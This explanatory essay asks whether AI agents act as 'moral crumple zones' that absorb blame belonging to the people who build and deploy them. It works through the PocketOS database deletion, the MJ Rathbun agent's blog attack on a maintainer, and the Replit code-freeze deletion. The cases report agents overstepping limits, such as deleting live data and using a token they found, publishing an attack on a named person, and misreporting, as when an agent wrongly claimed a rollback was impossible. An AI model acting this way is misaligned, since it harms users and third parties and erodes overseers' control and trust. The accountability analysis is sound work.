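# Blaming the AI Agent as a Moral Crumple Zone After Failures

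## What a moral crumple zone is and how an AI agent can become one

"The agent went rogue" is a common explanation when an AI agent deletes a company's database or breaks into somebody else's computers. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act (run commands, send messages, move money) as well as write text. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts intrusions into outside organisations' systems by agents from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic among the harms of 2026. Someone who reads only that an agent went rogue learns which software did the damage, but not who gave it a password to the database or who decided that it could delete records without asking anyone first.

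Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for the part of a system that absorbs blame for a failure it had little power to prevent. She posted a draft, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), online before publishing the finished article, Elish (2019). In her cases, a human such as a pilot or a reactor operator takes the blame. The question for agent failures is whether the software can also take on responsibility that belongs to the people who built it, equipped it or set it to work.

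### The people around an agent

Suppose an employee at an online shop tells a coding agent to clear out some old test data. The agent's account also has access to the live customer database, and the agent deletes that instead.

The *developer* is whoever trains the model or builds the product around it. Often one company trains the language model and another turns it into a coding tool, so it matters which one the term refers to in a given account. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to systems, which here is the shop. The *user* is the person who sets the agent's task or writes its standing instructions, which here is the employee. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop at home is both deployer and user.

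*Permissions* are what the agent's accounts and credentials technically allow it to do, whatever its instructions say. *Configuration* means the settings and standing instructions that a user or deployer chooses, such as whether the agent must get approval before deleting anything. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference is important. If the shop had written "never touch the live database" into the agent's instructions, that would have been configuration, and the account could still have deleted everything. Removing the account's right to delete live data would have changed its permissions, and that limit would hold even if the model misread its instructions, unless the agent found some other way in.

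### Causing harm, deserving blame, answering in law

The word "responsible" has several senses, and stories about rogue agents rely on that ambiguity. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the shop, one such set contains the agent's delete command, the account that reached live data and the absence of an approval step. If any one of these were missing, the others would not suffice. So the command was a cause, and so was somebody's decision about the account. Porter and colleagues chose this test partly because it does not single out one cause, so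 investigators don't have to argue about which cause mattered most.

*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame. On their account, a party deserves blame for an outcome only if it was a cause, could practically have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. *Legal responsibility* means being answerable in law, through punishment or compensation. Only a legal person, such as a company, can bear it, and no legal system recognizes AI systems as legal persons.

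Porter and colleagues conclude that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. They argue that it cannot be morally responsible because it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because they think AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. "The agent deleted the database" is still a true causal statement, but readers go wrong when they take it to settle who deserves blame or who has to pay.

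### Elish's argument

Elish argues that designers, managers, regulators and the operator on duty share control of a complex automated system, but when it fails, the blame falls on the nearest human.

Her first case is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days before, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much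 water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Elish objects that the coverage focused largely on the operators' mistakes, though she does not deny that they made things worse. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chose not to shut the reactor down, and workers had orders to test valves in a way that cut corners. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

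The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which Airbus had begun to replace on this model but not on this aircraft. The autopilot then handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but at the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so each correct attempt to lower the nose set it off again. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, along with the crew's responses, whereas American news outlets began their coverage with the pilots' role.

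Elish's explanation covers regulation as well as journalism. For decades, American regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as software has taken over more of the flying. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Decades of research show that people are bad at taking over in an emergency after hours of watching. But if the pilot gets that time and the handover still goes wrong, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed.

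This is why Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. The rules and the design can produce one without anyone intending it. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the human inside, a moral crumple zone, in Elish's words, "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense. She adds that people who exercise control through the automation, such as engineers, also escape accountability.

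Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The technicians escaped blame because they had no way of seeing the fault, inquiries had run for months before the story became public, and the error was plainly in the software. The phrase "Computer Mistake" appeared in a *New York Times* headline. Elish concludes that not every automated system turns its operator into a moral crumple zone. But clearing the technicians did not by itself identify the people responsible. She notes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the same accidents to show how a crowd of programmers and executives can hide the responsibility of key individuals.

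### The idea turned round

In the shop, the component nearest the failure is software. The agent issued the command, its name is on the log entry, and blaming it makes a better story than blaming an account with badly set permissions. An explanation that stops at the agent leaves out the developer that built the product, the deployer that equipped it and whoever configured it.

Calling an AI agent a moral crumple zone extends Elish's concept and reverses its usual victim, which she does not do herself. In her account, the victim is a human operator and the technology looks faultless, whereas here the technology looks guilty and the humans behind it look unlucky. Porter and colleagues come closer to the reversed version. They warn that companies and individuals can hide behind the complexity and independence of an AI system, and they treat any talk of *transferring* moral responsibility to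 one as illegitimate.

People still get blamed for machines' mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not have, and a nurse who is blamed because it was her job to catch the mistake. After a single failure, both the agent and a person can be blamed. A shop can say that its agent went rogue, while the agent's developer says that the shop's employee should have read the command before approving it. The developer has less to gain than the shop from blaming the agent, because the agent is its product.

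### Where the comparison fails

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing damage in a crash. Operators who are blamed for a failure also absorb damage, since they can lose their jobs and may have to pay. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her properly, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues point out that she alone carried criminal liability.

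A blamed agent takes no damage of this kind. It has no wages, and no court can order it to pay. The deployer may switch it off, which is a small loss to the deployer. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), Elish asked who bears the risk of technology companies' experiments. In her cases, the operator bears much of it. When the agent gets the blame, whoever suffered the loss is left with it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that when lines of accountability blur, harms look like accidents and victims bear the "bad luck". Nguyen and colleagues call one version of this *blame leakage*. Once people learn that an AI system cannot bear fault, the blame they had given it often passes to the victim or the user and not to the deploying company.

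Blaming the agent also hinders prevention. A company that accepts "rogue agent" as the diagnosis will probably buy a different agent or write a stricter instruction without changing the account that has access to live data. Elish's cases carry the same danger, since disciplining a reactor operator does not add the gauge that the control room lacked.

Elish writes partly in defense of the pilots and operators, who bore more blame than their share of control could justify. If Porter and colleagues are right about moral agency, blaming an AI agent is a mistake that wrongs whoever is left with the loss, not the agent. Human workers who were told to cut corners can also say who told them, whereas the deployer or developer usually holds the agent's logs and may prefer not to publish them.

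Elish's idea of control is harder to apply to AI agents than her ideas of harm and injustice. The operators she describes acted on bad information inside a system that other people had arranged, and an agent is often in a similar position because it did not choose its credentials. But an agent may also do something that its instructions forbade and that no sensible deployer would have expected. An investigator should then examine the software's behaviour, and also the decisions of the people who trained, tested and released the model.

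Blaming an AI agent does not automatically clear the people involved. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people who blamed an AI system also blamed its developers more. The word "absorb" suggests that there is a fixed amount of blame and that people are spared whatever the machine takes, which may be wrong.

The concept of a moral crumple zone applies only in part to an AI agent, but it is still useful. Blame can fall on something other than whoever had control. Explanations of a failure focus on the most visible component and can leave out the people who set the conditions, even if nobody planned it. A blamed agent can take up attention that would otherwise go to those people. The rest of the metaphor does not apply, because the agent bears none of the loss and the technology itself is being blamed.

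### Earlier versions of the idea

People were blaming computers long before computers could hold a conversation. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imagined computer errors, one of which gave a cancer patient too much radiation. About a fifth of the students, or roughly six, consistently blamed the computer itself. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but the students' reasons are useful. Nearly all the justifications for blaming the computer cited its part in the chain of events, while most of those for blaming people cited negligence or another failure to meet a reasonable standard. The students used the same word to mean causal responsibility when they spoke of the machine and moral responsibility when they spoke of its makers.

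A year later Nissenbaum named "the computer as scapegoat" as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the many hands through which software passes, the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards, and an industry that owned its products without accepting liability for them. Once people have found an explanation, she wrote, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". It is easy to blame the computer because it now does work that a person in a position of responsibility used to do, so it seems to take on the blame too. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays an active causal part but has no intent.

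The comparison fits agents a little less well, because whoever fires a gun has usually chosen the target, while the shop's employee never chose to delete the customer database. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited her barriers for machine learning and accept that such a system may in some sense make a choice, though without deliberate intention. They also identified newer excuses. Suppose a tumour detector is right 94% of the time, as its engineers promised. The engineers can then excuse each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, as if nobody had decided to accept that error rate. Randomness in training can be used as an excuse in the same way. A deployer who says "language models are unpredictable" is making a similar excuse if they knew this when they gave the model an administrator's account.

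Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe something more active. Their example is a head of department who wants to abolish a field of study and has the power to do it. She hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way, and when colleagues protest, she says that the committee decided. On their definition a party launders its agency when:

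1. it is morally responsible for some domain;
2. it ensures that something else (a process, a person, an entity) plays a causal part in that domain;
3. it ascribes to that other thing's actions, openly or by implication, morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. it thereby obscures how far it is itself a cause;
5. as a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

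Laundering is wrong mainly because of the last condition. Rubel and colleagues hold that being responsible means owing others your reasons, and laundering stops others from asking for them. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system offered "Jew hater" as a category of people to target. Facebook replied that algorithms had generated the category from what users typed, and an executive said that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was no doubt true. They still call the reply laundering, because it directed critics' attention to the algorithm and away from the company's choice to sell advertising with so little human oversight.

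A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) uses the term "responsibility laundering" for the manoeuvre of saying "it wasn't me, the agent did it", and fears that legal personhood for AI agents would make it official. Laundering is something a party does, whereas a moral crumple zone can form without anyone acting to create it. Laundering also differs from a *responsibility gap* because it presupposes that a responsible party exists. A responsibility gap is the disputed idea that for some harms no human can fairly take the blame, because nobody could foresee or control what the machine did.

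Delegation alone does not meet the definition. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second head of department who expects the same vote but sets up the committee because she believes in democratic government. She only has to explain the delegation, and she can. Much the same distinction applies to agent failures. A shop that writes "our agent deleted the live database, through an administrator's account that we gave it, after we had switched off the approval step" names the agent as a cause without laundering anything. If the shop writes only that the agent went rogue, it makes the software seem independent. This draws attention away from the account and the missing approval step, so customers do not know to ask about either.

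## Reconstructing who gave the agent the power to do harm

The shop's customers did not know to ask about the account or the approval step. An investigator can avoid the same mistake by working out what the harm needed before reading anyone's explanation of it. The first step is to write down exactly what the harm was. The second is to list every condition without which it would not have happened, or would have been much smaller. Then, for each condition, ask four control questions:

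1. Who set it?
2. Who could have changed it?
3. What would the change have cost?
4. What did those people know at the time?

The list uses Porter and colleagues' idea of a cause, so a condition stays on it even if another seems more important. Setting a condition is different from being able to change it. For example, a hosting company decides where it stores its customers' backups, but a customer can also keep a copy elsewhere. The questions about cost and knowledge are included because blame, unlike causation, depends on the answers. Someone could have prevented almost any failure at some cost, so listing a condition doesn't by itself show that anyone is to blame.

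One of the parties usually writes the first account and mixes its explanation with the facts. The investigator has to separate out the facts (which command ran, which credentials it used, what the other system did with the command) and leave the explanation for later. The PocketOS case is good practice because two companies with opposed interests described the same event.

### What happened at PocketOS

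On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on the social network X the next day.

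The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a test version of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. Its login details did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an *API token*, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may give commands. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, and Railway's system took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live data, along with its backups.

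On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that Railway had restored the data within about thirty minutes of the two men getting in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The recovery was apparently complete, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

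The investigator therefore has to explain a different harm from the one Jacobs (2026) described in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, which was the permanent loss of months of data recorded since the old backup. The loss would have been permanent only if no other copy existed, and Railway had one. The actual harm was a few days without recent records and a great deal of emergency work for small businesses. That harm depended partly on what happened after the agent had finished. There was no way to undo the deletion, and many hours passed before someone who could restore the data did so.

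### The token, the deletion and the backups

The credential mismatch is the earliest condition and probably the least useful one. Crane does not explain how it arose. PocketOS could presumably have corrected it easily, but developers run into such mismatches all the time, and another obstacle might have led the agent to the same "fix".

The token is more important. Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". He may be right that nobody at PocketOS decided to let the agent delete live data, but the agent could have had that permission without anyone deciding to grant it. In the version of Cursor's *Agent Security* online in May 2026, the agent could read files and search code without approval, although users could list files it must not open. Cursor's *Run Modes*, from August,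 adds that by default the agent may also read files outside the project's folder. If the defaults in April were similar, the agent could have read the token from the start.

An agent therefore effectively has the permissions of its own accounts and of every credential it can read. At PocketOS, being able to read a file let the agent delete the database. Jacobs writes that PocketOS's agent "was allowed" to work with production-level access, which suggests a decision that Crane denies having made. More accurately, PocketOS kept a token for its live systems where the agent could read it. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises Crane for storing the token there and Railway for giving it so much power.

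How much power the token needed to have is disputed. Crane says that every Railway token in effect opens everything, that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years, and that Railway gave no warning when he created his. Railway's reply came on the Tuesday after the deletion, from its developer relations engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists four levels of access:

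- an account token, which covers everything in the customer's account;
- a workspace token, which covers one workspace;
- a project token, which covers one project and can cover a single environment, such as staging;
- OAuth, a login system through which a user grants specific permissions to an outside application.

Crane's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

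So Crane seems to be wrong that Railway couldn't limit a token to one environment. His claim that it couldn't limit a token to certain types of operation is better supported. Workspace and project tokens work only within a given workspace or project, but Abdelwahab's description mentions no limit on what they can do there. If the domains belonged to the live system, a project token for that system might have been able to delete the same volume. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but this is true only if one of the narrower tokens could have managed the domains without also having access to the live storage.

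When the command arrived, Railway's system checked the token and deleted the volume at once. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. A customer, sungkhum, asked on Railway's forum what the company would change, in a thread titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Someone replying on Railway's behalf said that deletions through the website had had a grace period "for some time". Railway had thus already recognised the danger and built a remedy, but had not applied it to the route this command took. It added the delay there within days of the incident.

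Railway had a reason to keep the older route simple, since other companies' automated scripts send commands to it and a script cannot respond to an "are you sure?" prompt. This is a fair defence of omitting the prompt, but not of omitting a delay, which lets the script carry on and still leaves time to undo the deletion. A delay is also more reliable than some of the safeguards Crane asks for. He wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, but one of his examples is typing the volume's name, which an agent could probably do as easily as it supplied the volume's identification number. A text message to a person's phone would be a better check, as long as the agent had no access to the phone's messages.

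Crane's and Railway's accounts are easiest to reconcile on the backups. Crane complains that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so that one deletion removed both, and he quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He writes that the command made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway now delays their deletion as well. Both accounts can be true, and a customer who looked at the screen that Friday would have concluded that everything recent was gone. PocketOS could have protected itself by regularly copying its data to another company's storage, which takes some money and staff time but does not require anyone to predict what an agent will do.

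### The rules the agent broke

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor adds its own instructions to the user's. Crane's evidence that the agent broke these rules is mostly the so-called confession, a statement the agent wrote afterwards. Its value as evidence is a separate question. Crane adds that the rules cited in the confession are consistent with PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's published instructions.

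The rule that the agent quoted at greatest length forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. The command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so the rule, taken literally, did not cover it. Any sensible employee would have understood that a ban on irreversible changes to code also ruled out deleting the customer database, but the model had to infer this because the rule did not say it.

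An *instruction* is part of the text that a model receives. Cursor combines its own instructions, the project's rules, the user's request and the results of earlier steps, and the model generates the next step from all of this text. A rule against destructive commands makes the model less likely to produce one, but it does not stop a command the model has already produced, because no other program checks the command against the rule.

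A *permission*, by contrast, takes effect when the agent's command reaches Railway's server, which looks up the token and either carries out the command or refuses. The server never receives the project's rules, and the model's reasons for sending the command don't affect its decision. Abdelwahab writes that Railway treated the request as it would have treated one from an automated script. If the token had lacked the right to delete volumes, the server would have refused. Crane draws the same distinction in his post, where he writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

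An approval step can be an instruction to the agent or a limit on what it can do, depending on how the developer builds it. "Ask me before you delete anything" is an instruction if it is only a sentence in the project's rules. If the program holds each command until a person clicks a button, the approval limits the agent even if the model doesn't follow the instruction. Cursor's *Run Modes* contains both kinds of control. Users can describe commands they want blocked in plain language, and a feature called Auto-review considers those descriptions when deciding whether a command may run. Cursor also offers a *sandbox*, which prevents commands from reading protected files, writing outside approved folders or contacting arbitrary internet addresses. Auto-review is better than leaving the decision to the agent alone, but it still has to interpret the user's words. A working sandbox that did not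 allow connections to Railway would have stopped the PocketOS command without interpreting anything.

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but within those limits the outcome still depends on the model and its instructions. With a token that could only manage domains, the agent could not have deleted the database, but it could still have taken a customer's website offline. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" through Railway's own connection for AI tools. That connection offers a fixed set of operations, but an agent can still use one of them at the wrong time. Narrow permissions also get in the way of work, which is why people so often grant broad ones.

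### The approval setting that Crane leaves out

Crane never says which approval setting PocketOS was using in Cursor. The agent sent its command through the terminal, where developers type commands to a computer. Cursor stated in May that terminal commands needed the user's approval by default. Users could turn on automatic approval if they accepted the risk, or list commands that the agent could run without approval. Cursor warned that such a list was not a security guarantee, and told users never to choose the "Run Everything" mode, which skips all checks.

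If the same defaults applied in April, there are three possibilities. Somebody at PocketOS may have approved the command, in which case it matters what they saw, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. Or somebody may have switched off approval for commands of this kind, which would make the setting PocketOS's choice, although Cursor built and offered the option. Or approval may have been on and Cursor failed to enforce it. Crane cites a precedent from December 2025, when a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user agrees.

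According to Leib, Crane later told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop" and asked what happens when there isn't one. Crane may have meant that nobody was checking the agent's commands that day, or may only have been commenting on the industry. PocketOS could settle the matter by publishing its Cursor settings and the record of the session. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much of this condition was due to PocketOS and how much to Cursor.

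### What Anthropic knew about the model

Anthropic had no part in the token, the approval setting or the backups. But it did train and release a model that would use a token it had found without asking, and it had seen similar behavior in its own tests. Before the incident, The American Bazaar reported that in those tests Claude Opus 4.6 had found and used other users' authentication tokens and sent emails without approval. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* also reports that the model was at times too eager in coding work and took risky actions without asking permission.

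In the system card for Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic publishes with each major model, Anthropic lists "ignoring explicit constraints" among the behaviours it measures. It warns that a low score does not guarantee that a behaviour will never occur in real use, because about 100,000 test queries built from some 750 scenarios are certain to miss some very rare failures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the system card of a different Anthropic model, puts Opus 4.6's rate of destructive behaviour at between 40% and 48% in one set of coding tests. Part of the conversation in those tests was written in advance, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model does damage in ordinary work.

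Anthropic could have trained the model further or held it back. Either would have been a far greater burden than moving a token, and further training might not have removed the behaviour. Anthropic published its findings, so Cursor, which chose to offer this model inside a product that can run commands, could have read that the model sometimes used credentials nobody had given it. Crane could have read the system card too, though a small rental-software company is less likely to do so.

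### The conditions by party

The table uses the four control questions. The effort listed for each change is a rough estimate, except where Railway later made the change, which showed how quickly it could be done.

| Party | Condition it set | What it could have changed, and at what cost | What it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Mismatched credentials in staging (probably its own) | Correct them; cheap, but another obstacle might have had the same effect | Not disclosed |
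| PocketOS | A powerful token in a file that the agent could read | Delete the token or move it; minutes | Crane had created it, but says he did not know what it could do |
| PocketOS | No usable copy of the data newer than three months outside Railway's control | Copy the data elsewhere regularly; some money and staff time | Railway's documentation covered the risk, but Crane says he was unaware of it |
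| PocketOS or Cursor | No effective human check on the command | Require approval, or make it work; slower work for users, or engineering time for Cursor | Depends on the undisclosed setting |
| Cursor | File reading without approval | Hide files with credentials by default; more interruptions | It gave users a way to block files |
| Cursor | Safety rules that only the model applied | Hold destructive commands for a person in every mode; less freedom for users who want an unattended agent | It warned users that its list of allowed commands was no guarantee |
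| Railway | Tokens with more power than the task needed | Offer narrower tokens and label them clearly; design work | Customers had asked for narrower tokens, according to Crane |
| Railway | Immediate deletion through the older route | Add the existing 48-hour delay; days | It had already built the delay for its website |
| Railway | Backups that disappeared with the volume | Delay their deletion too; days | Its own documentation described the problem |
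| Anthropic | A model that would use a token it had found without asking | Train the model further or hold it back; expensive, with an uncertain result | Its tests had shown similar behaviour |

The number of rows doesn't measure anyone's share of the blame, since an investigator can split one condition into three or merge three into one. The answers within each row are more informative. The immediate deletion is the clearest finding against any party, because Railway set that condition, only Railway could change it, and it had already built the remedy. PocketOS's token was even easier to deal with. Crane says in his defence that he did not know what the token gave access to, and Railway partly supports him by admitting that its process was unclear. Still, he kept a token for his hosting account where an agent could reach it, and it would have been reasonable to check what the token allowed.

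### What Crane blamed and how the companies replied

Crane sums up the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and backup architecture. He accuses Cursor of marketing safety features that do not work. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse, because they are part of its design and affect every customer. He also notes that Railway was promoting its connection for AI agents the day before the deletion, which is good evidence that it expected agents to give commands to its systems. He leaves the responsibility of Anthropic's model for a later post.

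Crane attributes every failure on his list to another company. He mentions storing the token only to say that he would not have done it if Railway had warned him, and he says nothing about his approval settings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X called the incident user error. The table partly supports both those users and Crane, and Railway's own repairs confirm several of his complaints.

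Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had decided to call an old route that lacked the delay. He began by placing the problem with the customer's software, but he also named two of the conditions, one of which was Railway's own. A reader could at least ask who issued the token and why the old route had no delay.

Cursor seems not to have replied publicly in the days after the incident. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery. Cursor later revised its documentation. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks such changes, recorded in June that Auto-review had become the default mode and that Cursor now described its allowlists and automatic classifier as "best-effort guardrails", not hard security boundaries. That record does not connect the revision to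 PocketOS.

The standard categories of developer and deployer can also leave out a party. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. Railway did not develop or deploy the agent, so it is named as neither, although its software appears in a list of implicated systems. An automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause. Anyone who started from that entry and asked only about developers and deployers would miss Railway, the only party that could have delayed the deletion.

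### MJ Rathbun and the agent's personality file

The PocketOS agent acted against its instructions, but in a case from February 2026 the instructions were among the conditions that made the harm possible. An agent called MJ Rathbun was running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own AI agents. It submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the request. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded by publishing a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code.

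The agent's operator, who was both its user and its deployer, came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* describes a setup with an isolated virtual machine, accounts that belonged only to the agent, and several AI models in rotation. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the file that defined the agent's personality in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his site, The Shamblog.

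That file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It told the agent to have strong opinions, push back when it was right and champion free speech. The only real rule, according to the file, was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The operator had separately told the agent to blog frequently about its work and manage its own schedule. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

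The operator says that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. That may well be true, but the operator also gave the agent an account that could publish to the web without review, told it to use that account often, and discouraged it from checking first. Reading each post before publication would have taken a few minutes. It is harder to say what the operator could have foreseen. Shambaugh himself remarks that the file is ordinary and has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. A reasonable person might have expected it to lead to rude comments, but not a researched attack on a named volunteer.

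It is also somewhat unclear who wrote the file. The standard version from OpenClaw's developer includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator says they do not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. Even if the agent added those lines, the developer had supplied the invitation and the operator had left it in place.

Shambaugh gives odds for the possible explanations:

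- 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, with a personality file that came from the operator, from the agent's own edits or from a mixture of the two;
- 20% that the operator ordered the attack or approved it;
- 5% that a person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and pretended to be an agent.

His evidence for the first includes a continuous 59-hour run of activity, and research done too fast for a person working by hand. But the operator is anonymous, and the only logs are of the agent's public actions on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The odds are also his own judgment, and he was the target. The control questions lead to a human under every explanation on his list, but the explanations differ in how much that person knew, and so in how much blame that person deserves.

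There is better evidence of what the operator knew in the days after the post. The agent told its operator that people were reacting badly, and the operator replied only that it should "act more professional". They kept it running for six days after the attack and have not explained why. By that time they knew what it had done, and they would have lost only the experiment by switching it off.

The operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with separate accounts to keep it away from their personal data, but no comparable limit protected anyone else. The operator also switched between models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The public record does not identify the model that wrote the attack, so the model developer's row in a table for this case would be blank.

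## How talk of the agent's motives hides permissions and design

The four control questions lead to people and the decisions they made. Public accounts of agent failures often instead use an *intentional narrative*, which explains an event by what the agent wanted, decided, feared or ignored. The story of a coding agent that deleted a database in July 2025 is a clear example.

### Jason Lemkin and the Replit agent

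Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had spent about nine days building an app for it with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The Stack reports that the agent used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. So Replit developed the product, Anthropic developed the models, and Lemkin was the user and, through SaaStr, the deployer.

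Lemkin was posting about the project on X, and on 18 July he wrote that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database". A code freeze is a period when nobody should change the software. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies, and the agent had kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

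In replies to Lemkin, shown in screenshots that Analytics India Magazine describes, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on finding an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe. It called this a "catastrophic error in judgment". It also wrote that Lemkin could not get the data back, because a *rollback* (a return to an earlier saved state) did not cover databases and it had destroyed every version. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

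Gil, a reporter for the technology site Gizmodo, wrote that Lemkin had nicknamed the agent "Replie", and that the agent had deleted the database and then tried to cover it up.

### How the story moves attention

Grammar helps to hide an agent's permissions and design. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that a verb such as "says" presents its subject as acting on purpose, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". They think that grammar may only reinforce the habit of seeing a mind in software, not cause it. But in an account of a failure, a sentence about the agent also makes it easier to leave out the people involved. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened "despite the system being in a designated 'code and action freeze'". Lemkin had designated the freeze by telling the agent to stop making changes.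 Replit had built nothing to enforce that instruction, and SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze was impossible on Replit's platform. Naming Lemkin and Replit makes the freeze look more like a request than a barrier that the agent broke through.

Panic is an answer to "why did it do that?", but "why could it do that?" is a more useful question. The agent could do it because the app had one database for both testing and live use, so an agent that was still developing the app had direct access to the real records. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue. It also asks "Our fault?" and explains that it had never imagined the two databases were the same. Someone who learns this knows what to change before the next agent makes a mistake, whatever the reason for that mistake.

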